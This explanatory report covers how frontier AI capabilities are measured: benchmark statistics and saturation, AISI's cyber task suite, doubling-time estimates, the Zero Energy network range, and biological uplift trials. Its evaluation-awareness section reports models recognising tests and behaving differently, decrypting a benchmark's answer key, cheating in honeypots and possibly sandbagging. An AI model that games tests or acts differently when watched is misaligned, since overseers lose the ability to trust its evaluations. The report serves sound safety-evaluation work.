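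Chance adds to the uncertainty. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails all 100 attempts, the rate could still be almost 3%, and an attacker who made another 100 attempts at that rate would very probably succeed at least once.

A model can also pass a test without having the skill being tested, for example by finding the answer online or exploiting a mistake in the grading. Testers therefore need to read the records of its successful attempts as well as its failures.

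Developers often write that they "could not rule out" a capability. This means their evidence wasn't good enough to show that the model falls below the threshold, not that the model has crossed it or even probably has. For example, according to the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold in cyber, but treated it as High anyway and turned on the corresponding safeguards. Astra, by contrast, did turn out to meet the threshold that OpenAI had been unable to rule out.

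The phrase can describe different situations. The model may have come close to the threshold on a hard test, it may have passed every easy test while the developer had no harder one ready, or the developer may have run out of time. Treating the model as dangerous makes sense in all three cases, but only the first provides much evidence about the model. Anyone who uses the phrase in a report should explain which test would have settled the question and why nobody ran it.

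### Saturated tests and leaked answers

A test is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Scores on Cybench, a security test, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, another security test. The next model can at best match that score, however much more capable it is. A saturated test still gives a lower bound on a model's ability, but the real ability may be much higher.

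Saturation also removes an easy way of ruling a capability out. As long as models fail at tasks much easier than a real attack, an assessor can be fairly confident that they can't carry out the attack. Once they pass, the assessor needs harder tasks, which take longer to build and run, and may also need experts to spend days establishing how long each one takes.

Leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is. The answers may be in its training data, or it may find them on the internet during the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which measures how well models find obscure information on the web, the model in some cases recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that benchmark answers also leak through academic papers, blog posts and public code discussions.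 Finding and decrypting an answer key takes considerable skill, but a score obtained that way doesn't measure the ability the test was designed for.

Developers may also train models on the format of a popular test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests that learning how capture-the-flag challenges usually work could raise a model's score, even if the model has never seen the specific challenges in the test. This hypothesis is plausible, since human candidates also do better after practising with old exam papers. If it is correct, keeping the questions secret only partly solves the problem.

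The usual remedy is new or private tasks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested models on software flaws that, researchers attested, had no specific public solution. Other groups use live competitions, or read the agent's logs to see whether it exploited a flaw or looked up the answer. But private tasks are harder for outsiders to check, so readers have to trust the tester about how difficult and realistic they are.

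### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It matters most in tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats or ignores a warning. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of this ability, explains that a model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it can tell that a simulation has no real consequences. In capability tests, the main concern is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

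Models' awareness that they are being tested has increased quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. When researchers removed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

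*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in tests and in real deployment. The models worked as agents on long tasks. At some point in each task, the agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models decided well less often in the tests than in comparable situations in deployment, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

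Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to the success rate, but telling them the evaluation's purpose made a large difference, and the correct and incorrect purposes moved the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and production was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. This suggests that a model's beliefs about what a test measures affect the result more than its awareness of being tested.

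An informal experiment seems at first to contradict this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published on 11 November, describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a situation designed to tempt the model to cheat. The experiment compared runs with and without this line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

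| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

However, the added line also hints at the purpose by mentioning that the benchmark measures behaviour, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding quite well. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. If that pattern holds, a low cheating rate in honeypots may partly measure how well a model recognises honeypots.

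Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of test awareness therefore doesn't by itself invalidate a result. Evaluators still take it seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

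Counting such remarks also misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview, reports that researchers looked inside Claude Mythos and found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Outside testers usually can't look inside a model this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to recognise tests without saying so, with a marker that labels each instance. That should help researchers check whether their detection methods work.

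OpenAI has become more cautious about what its tests show. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. One reason it gave was evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In December 2026, AISI warned that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

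Most of this evidence concerns propensity. In tests of hacking or biological ability, budgets that are too small and scaffolds that are too simple are still better-documented sources of error than deliberate underperformance. That could change, and testers would struggle to notice, because a model that sandbags well looks just like one that lacks the ability.

### Checking a published result

Before relying on a result, a reader should look for the following:

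- The exact model and the date of the test, since a later version may be more capable.
- The token budget, scaffold, tools and number of attempts. If scores were still rising at the highest budget, the real ceiling is higher.
- Whether safeguards were on, and how the testers counted refusals.
- Room at the top of the scale. A score near 100%, or a time horizon longer than the longest task, is a sign that the test was too easy or too short.
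- Precautions against leaked answers, including whether anyone read the records of successful attempts.
- For a claim that a model lacks a capability, evidence that the same methods bring out that capability in a model known to have it.
- For a claim about how a model behaves, a comparison with real use, or at least a check on whether the model recognised the test and what it thought the test was for.

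A result that falls short on some of these points can still justify precautions if it shows that a model has a dangerous capability, but a result used to justify removing safeguards should meet a much higher standard.

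## Tracking cyber-attack capability

To track a capability, testers must give successive models the same test under similar conditions. AISI has done this with hacking since 2023, using two kinds of test. The first is a suite of short, separate tasks, large enough to show a trend. The second is a smaller set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. These are closer to real attacks because a model has to plan and carry out a whole operation. In 2026, models reached the limits of the suite and then solved the hardest range AISI had built.

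### The task suite

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 tasks. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The tasks require skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography. AISI compares new models with old ones on 70 of the tasks, which fall into four levels of difficulty.

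| Level | Who could typically complete the tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with ten years or more | 8 |

AISI's trends report had defined apprentice tasks as needing less than a year's experience, so anyone comparing "apprentice-level" scores from different publications should check what the label means in each. The expert level, the highest, has only eight tasks, so a model that learns to solve one more reliably gains 12.5 percentage points there, which can look like a large advance on a chart.

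AISI also places every task on a single scale according to how long it takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The estimates may be inaccurate, and the timings depend on which experts took part.

### From success rates to a doubling time

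With a length for every task, AISI can work out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's method, which AISI follows, the curve is logistic. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the model's success rate on tasks of that length, h is the 50% time horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 80% gives t = h / 4^(1/k). If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time completes half-hour tasks 80% of the time.

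A time horizon reported without its success rate is therefore hard to interpret. AISI's 2026 estimates focus on the 80% success rate. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, attempted within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

To find the doubling time, AISI takes the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

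H = H₀ × 2^(m/T)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and T is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Modest differences in T have a large effect on the horizon. If it doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year and eightfold in two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold in a year and about 34-fold in two.

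### How the estimate changed

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In its trends report, published around then, AISI called this doubling time an upper bound, so progress might have been faster. At 50% reliability, task length had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025.

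By February 2026, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI describes this as an acceleration, but the two estimates also cover different periods. The trends report's chart started in early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress sped up at that point, a trend measured from 2023 combines a slower period with a faster one, and the pace may have changed well over a year before AISI's estimate reflected it. AISI also based the task lengths in the earlier chart on expert estimates, which makes the two figures harder to compare.

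In April 2026, two models scored far above both trends. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the last one too when AISI removed the token limit. At one doubling every 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon at its release in September 2025 would have grown to about 45 minutes by April. The trend line was higher than that, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its time, but the new models were still well above it.

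In May, AISI was unsure whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. It has since raised its forecasts repeatedly and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

METR's measurements of software engineering, a broader skill than hacking, show a similar trend. Using METR's results as of May 2026, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The table compares these figures with the Lyptus Research estimate discussed earlier.

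| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | From early 2023, for the 50% figure | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | 50% | Models released since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data, analysed by AISI in May 2026 | Software engineering | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months (4 with Mythos Preview) | 7.2 times (8 with Mythos Preview) |

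The three groups used different tasks, so a quirk of one task set is unlikely to have produced the trend. But they used much the same method and tested many of the same models, so an error in the method could affect every row.

### How reliable the trend is

AISI checked whether its result depends on any single model by recalculating the pre-Mythos doubling time with each model left out in turn. The estimates ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, a narrow range for a curve based on few models. However, this check can't detect an error that affects all the models, such as a wrong estimate of the long tasks' length.

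If experts overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Overestimating only the long tasks would make the doubling time look too short. Suppose the horizon appears to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours in 23 months, which is 4.9 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the eight-hour tasks would really take experts four hours, the horizon doubled only 3.9 times, or once every 5.9 months.

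AISI also has the least evidence on long tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few humans have been timed on them. A larger set might include long tasks that models find much harder or much easier.

AISI can tell that the newest models have long time horizons, but not how long, because they succeed at nearly every task in the test suite. The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, and for these models that length is beyond the suite's longest task, which is 12 hours. The upper ends of AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are therefore very high.

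The token limit keeps the suite usable for a little longer, because without it models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. It also keeps conditions the same for old and new models. But it holds back recent models most, so the trend probably looks flatter than it is, as in Lyptus's study. The capped figures are better for tracking change under fixed conditions than for estimating what an attacker could achieve.

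Even a perfect index would cover only some of the skills attackers need. Still, AISI's evidence strongly indicates that the horizon has been doubling in months rather than years. The exact doubling time is much less certain, so plans can't rely on the difference between 4.2 and 4.7 months.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

A model that can do every part of an attack separately may still fail to combine them, because it has to keep track of what it has learned, choose what to try next and recover from mistakes over many hours. AISI's cyber ranges test whether models can do this. As recently as 2025, models mostly failed on the second and third of nine stages in one of its ranges.

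The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it explores the network, exploits weaknesses, steals credentials and moves from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones so testers can record partial progress. The model gets up to 100 million tokens, and the software around it condenses its earlier work so it can keep going.

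Partial scores distinguish a model that fails at once from one that nearly finishes, but they don't always explain the failure. For example, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a stall like this can mean either that the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or that it couldn't sustain a long plan.

Long chains of steps also help explain why results on ranges can jump. If an attack had 32 independent steps and each had to succeed the first time, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts. Raising that rate to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. In real attempts, the model can often retry a failed step, but small gains in reliability still add up over a long attack.

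AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, describes it as a seven-step attack. Cooling Tower was harder for models than The Last Ones, despite having far fewer steps.

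In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, but it didn't complete Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |

The Decoder noted that no model, including the earlier version of Mythos, had passed Cooling Tower before. A report on "Claude Mythos Preview" could therefore have been accurate in April and wrong by May, although the model's name hadn't changed. AISI also concluded that a later version of a model can change what the best AI can do without any new release.

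The table doesn't show whether the newer Mythos checkpoint or GPT-5.5 is better at The Last Ones. Even if they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint can complete the Cooling Tower attack, since it succeeded three times.

Both ranges were easier than a well-run company network. Their designers had planted an attack route, and there were no defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alarms. In their study of novices using AI agents, Sperisen and colleagues argued that testers needed to go beyond hacking puzzles and passive targets because models might soon saturate both. By the time AISI published its results in May, every stage of its two ranges had been solved.

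### Zero Energy

AISI then designed several harder ranges with advice from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The work took five months. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and follows many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling, in which designers work out in advance how someone might attack.

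AISI planted no route through the network, so to succeed, a model had to find weaknesses that the designers had presumably missed. This partly solves the answer-key problem that came up with cryptography, because testers using a range can check whether the model reached its goal without knowing the route beforehand.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results for three OpenAI models in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

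| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this range, under these conditions, is very likely at least 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped in any of the runs.

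Thesis9 points out that the five months of human work, which some coverage compared with the five-hour run, went into building the test, not passing it. A fair comparison would be with the time human attackers need to break into the same network. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely how much harder.

How the two Astra models got in may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this original research and had not seen models do it in its ranges before. Defenders can use a checklist to block known techniques, but it is less help against an attacker that looks for new weaknesses in a particular network.

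AISI concluded that both Astra models' results support the Critical rating, which under OpenAI's framework covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. This gives outside support to OpenAI's judgement. Until then, the company had been the main judge of whether its own models crossed its threshold.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive, since AISI notes that it might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. OpenAI released Sol in July, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The results could reflect very rapid progress between the two releases, or Sol may have only just fallen short of solving the range.

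### What the result shows about defended networks

Zero Energy shows that an AI model can, without human help, work its way through a network that competent people tried to secure. Several features of the test limit how far the result applies to real companies.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. The results are more relevant to attackers who can get round those safeguards, steal a model, or eventually download a comparable one.

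A configuration error in the network also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. Internet access was off throughout, so the models couldn't look anything up or download tools.

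Zero Energy mostly tested the third step in the earlier hospital example, in which the criminal group spreads from the first computer to the records. If a model made that step certain to succeed and changed nothing else, the group's illustrative chance of success would rise from 0.9% to 9%. The group would still usually fail because it would still have trouble getting in.

The foothold is a real limitation, but it is less reassuring than it may sound, because attackers can often use one that somebody else has left behind. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. A company that relies on its outer defences has reason to worry about what a model could do if they fail.

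The most important limitation is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. An alert team would have plenty of time to disconnect machines during a 15-hour attack, whereas a five-hour attack could start at ten in the evening and finish before anyone arrives at work. But a model that had to stay hidden might have to work more slowly, and these runs can't show by how much.

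Evidence from another tester, Irregular, suggests that staying hidden is a weak point. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on separate, smaller challenges.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and Sol failed every attempt, yet Astra was barely better than Sol at evasion and only six points ahead on Irregular's network challenges. Ranges are worth the expense because they can reveal large differences between models that would be hard to predict from their scores on such challenges.

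Irregular concluded that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI supported the Critical rating, which refers to hardened targets. The two groups tested different systems, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, which may explain why their conclusions seem to conflict. A network that follows many good practices may count as hardened and still have mistakes in it, as Zero Energy did. Until testers describe defences in a common way, readers will learn more from the defences a target had in place than from the label.

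Most real companies have larger networks than Zero Energy has in the range, along with cloud systems and staff who can be tricked. These differences could give an attacker more ways in, but also more to search through.

The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-secured organisation. It also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic government security standards. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks.

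The NCSC's reading fits the evidence well. The range is more like an organisation with weak security and no monitoring than one with a good security team, so poorly defended organisations should be more worried by the result. For well-defended organisations, the result mainly gives less reason to believe that careful design leaves an automated attacker with nothing to find. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models can probably do more than its published results show.

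### When a test takes longer to build than it lasts

Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Specialists had spent five months building the test, but the best models always solved it, so their success rate could no longer show improvement.

A rough calculation shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose designers start work on a new range when models can just complete attacks that take an expert 20 hours. The range takes five months to build and should stay difficult for a year after that, so they have to aim at models 17 months in the future. If they assume that horizons double every eight months, the range should take an expert about 87 hours. If horizons actually double every 4.7 months, models will be able to complete it ten months after work began, and it will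 stay difficult for only five months instead of twelve.

To last the full year at the faster pace, the range would have to take an expert about 245 hours, or six working weeks, to complete. Timing three experts on it would take more than four months of skilled labour. These numbers are only illustrative, because AISI calculates its horizons from the narrow suite and not from ranges. But an outdated estimate of the trend can lead testers to build a test that is already too easy when it opens.

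Testers can save time by reusing a network and changing the conditions. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that already have a foothold. In May, it also said it was adding active defences to its tests. A test with defenders would fill the most important gap in the evidence and would probably be harder too. Human defenders would make it less repeatable, because they get tired, learn and cost money. An AI defender would be cheaper and could improve as attackers do. But if testers upgraded it every few months, a steady score might hide a large rise in the attacker's capability, so they would need to keep an old defender for comparison.

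Time and cost also remain informative after success rates reach 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in a little over a third of the time and for about 40% of the cost. These figures matter in themselves, because more people can afford to try a cheaper attack on more targets. Testers should record them from the start, along with the number of alarms each run sets off, so that they can still see progress once every run succeeds.

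A range that the best models have solved can also show when other models catch up. Zero Energy so far has results only for OpenAI's models, but AISI expects to test other developers' models on it. Sol's failures suggest that the range can still distinguish between models released only a few months apart.

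## Tracking biological risk

AISI could test whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network by building a practice network, called a cyber range, and letting the model attack it. Biology has no equivalent. To show directly that a model could help someone cause an outbreak, testers would have to let a person make a dangerous pathogen. Instead, they test parts of the work and infer from the results whether the model could help with all of it.

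The tests range from written exams, which a computer can mark in minutes, to trials in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory. The more a test resembles real laboratory work, the longer it takes, and the older the tested models are by the time the results are available.

### Why biology is harder to measure than hacking

A model can find a software flaw, write code to exploit it and run the code without anyone doing physical work. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological abilities, points out in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that in biology somebody has to obtain materials and do physical work. It therefore expects dangerous capability to appear as a gradual increase in how much a model helps, with no single clear threshold. In Zero Energy, by contrast, a model either reached its goal or didn't.

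Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising and find hard to write down. One example is judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Experts disagree about how much lacking this knowledge holds novices back and how much of it an AI model can supply.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons, so testers use harmless tasks instead, such as growing ordinary cells, and can't be sure how closely the difficulty matches that of weapons work. Testers also withhold some questions and results that might help an attacker, and governments classify some of their own evidence.

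Incidents provide little help either. Criminals attack computers every day, but human-caused epidemics are too rare to show a trend. Suppose the chance of one is 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI makes causing one easier. The chance of ten years without one would be 97% in the first case and 86% in the second, so a quiet decade would hardly distinguish them. It would take nearly 250 quiet years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research group GovAI, draws on interviews and a forecasting survey to help make up for the lack of incident data.

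### Exams and troubleshooting tests

Written knowledge tests take the least effort to run, and developers can use them on every new model. A high score shows that a model knows facts relevant to dangerous work, many of which a determined person could look up. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such benchmarks are the most common type of test in developers' reports, that models soon score near the maximum on them, and that their implications for risk are uncertain.

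Troubleshooting tests are harder because test-takers must work out what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, which excludes explicitly hazardous material. The best-performing model was OpenAI's o3. It scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

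Models have since moved further ahead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for a related test on human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Every model in the comparison beat the human experts, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 43.8% because the questions are different. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test itself may not be comparable either, because the Beam report used only the 107 of its 279 questions that have no images.

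SecureBio publishes a dashboard covering more than three years of models from nine companies. It shows that frontier models have passed human-expert baselines and that scores are still rising. It also combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. But some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because they refuse more questions, so a fall in the index may reflect better safeguards rather than a loss of ability.

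SecureBio calls the Virology Capabilities Test a test of tacit knowledge. The researchers who ran the main laboratory trial, described below, say that such tests don't capture hands-on skill. Both can be right, since a model may give the advice an experienced colleague would give, and a novice may still lack the manual skill to carry it out. The tests also use questions experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

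Newer tests come closer to the decisions scientists make. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw data from wet labs, where people handle biological samples. OpenAI built the benchmark partly because older ones use tidy charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas real experiments often fail or give conflicting results.

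*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that a real laboratory had at a particular moment and asked them to choose the next experiment, in 20 tasks from drug discovery and genomics. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, plus or minus roughly seven or eight percentage points. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. If this applies to other laboratory work, a trained biologist who can supply the hint may gain more from a model than a novice can.

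### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They question a model at length, preferably with its safeguards off, and judge whether its advice would work. They can follow up on a promising answer and find problems that no exam question covers.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses worked examples to argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The examples are stronger evidence that models can give good guidance than that a novice would succeed with it, because specialists know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Expert judgements are also hard to compare between models unless the same people assess each model in the same way.

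A comparison group strengthens the evidence. The table gives results from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Study | Participants | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning with or without a model | No significant uplift |
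| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed weapons topics | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, but too small to be reliable |
| Anthropic's tests of the Claude 4 models, 2025 | Not stated | Controlled trial and expert red-teaming | 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
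| Computer-based study, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology tasks | Novices 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift on the main outcome |

The large effects all come from work on paper or on a computer, as does AISI's result for written virology protocols. But the early studies on paper found little effect, and the later ones used better models. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on both how good the model is and whether the task involves physical lab work. Comparing these studies can't cleanly separate the two factors, because each study used different participants and scored them differently.

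### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the American non-profit Active Site. It tested large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, with 153 people who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half of the participants came from biological fields.

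An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The AI group could choose among frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

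The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than doubled its chances. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

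Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because far fewer finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than three times as many people as this trial had, each spending up to 156 hours in a laboratory.

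Other results favoured the AI group. Its success rate was higher in four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but no difference was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in growing cells was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step.

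When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned analysis. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little. The trial provides no good evidence of a large effect, and a fivefold effect looks very unlikely on the pooled estimate.

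The novices' experience with the models helps to explain this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to think them less useful, while people without access increasingly thought the models would have helped. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they never showed a model their lab work. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users.

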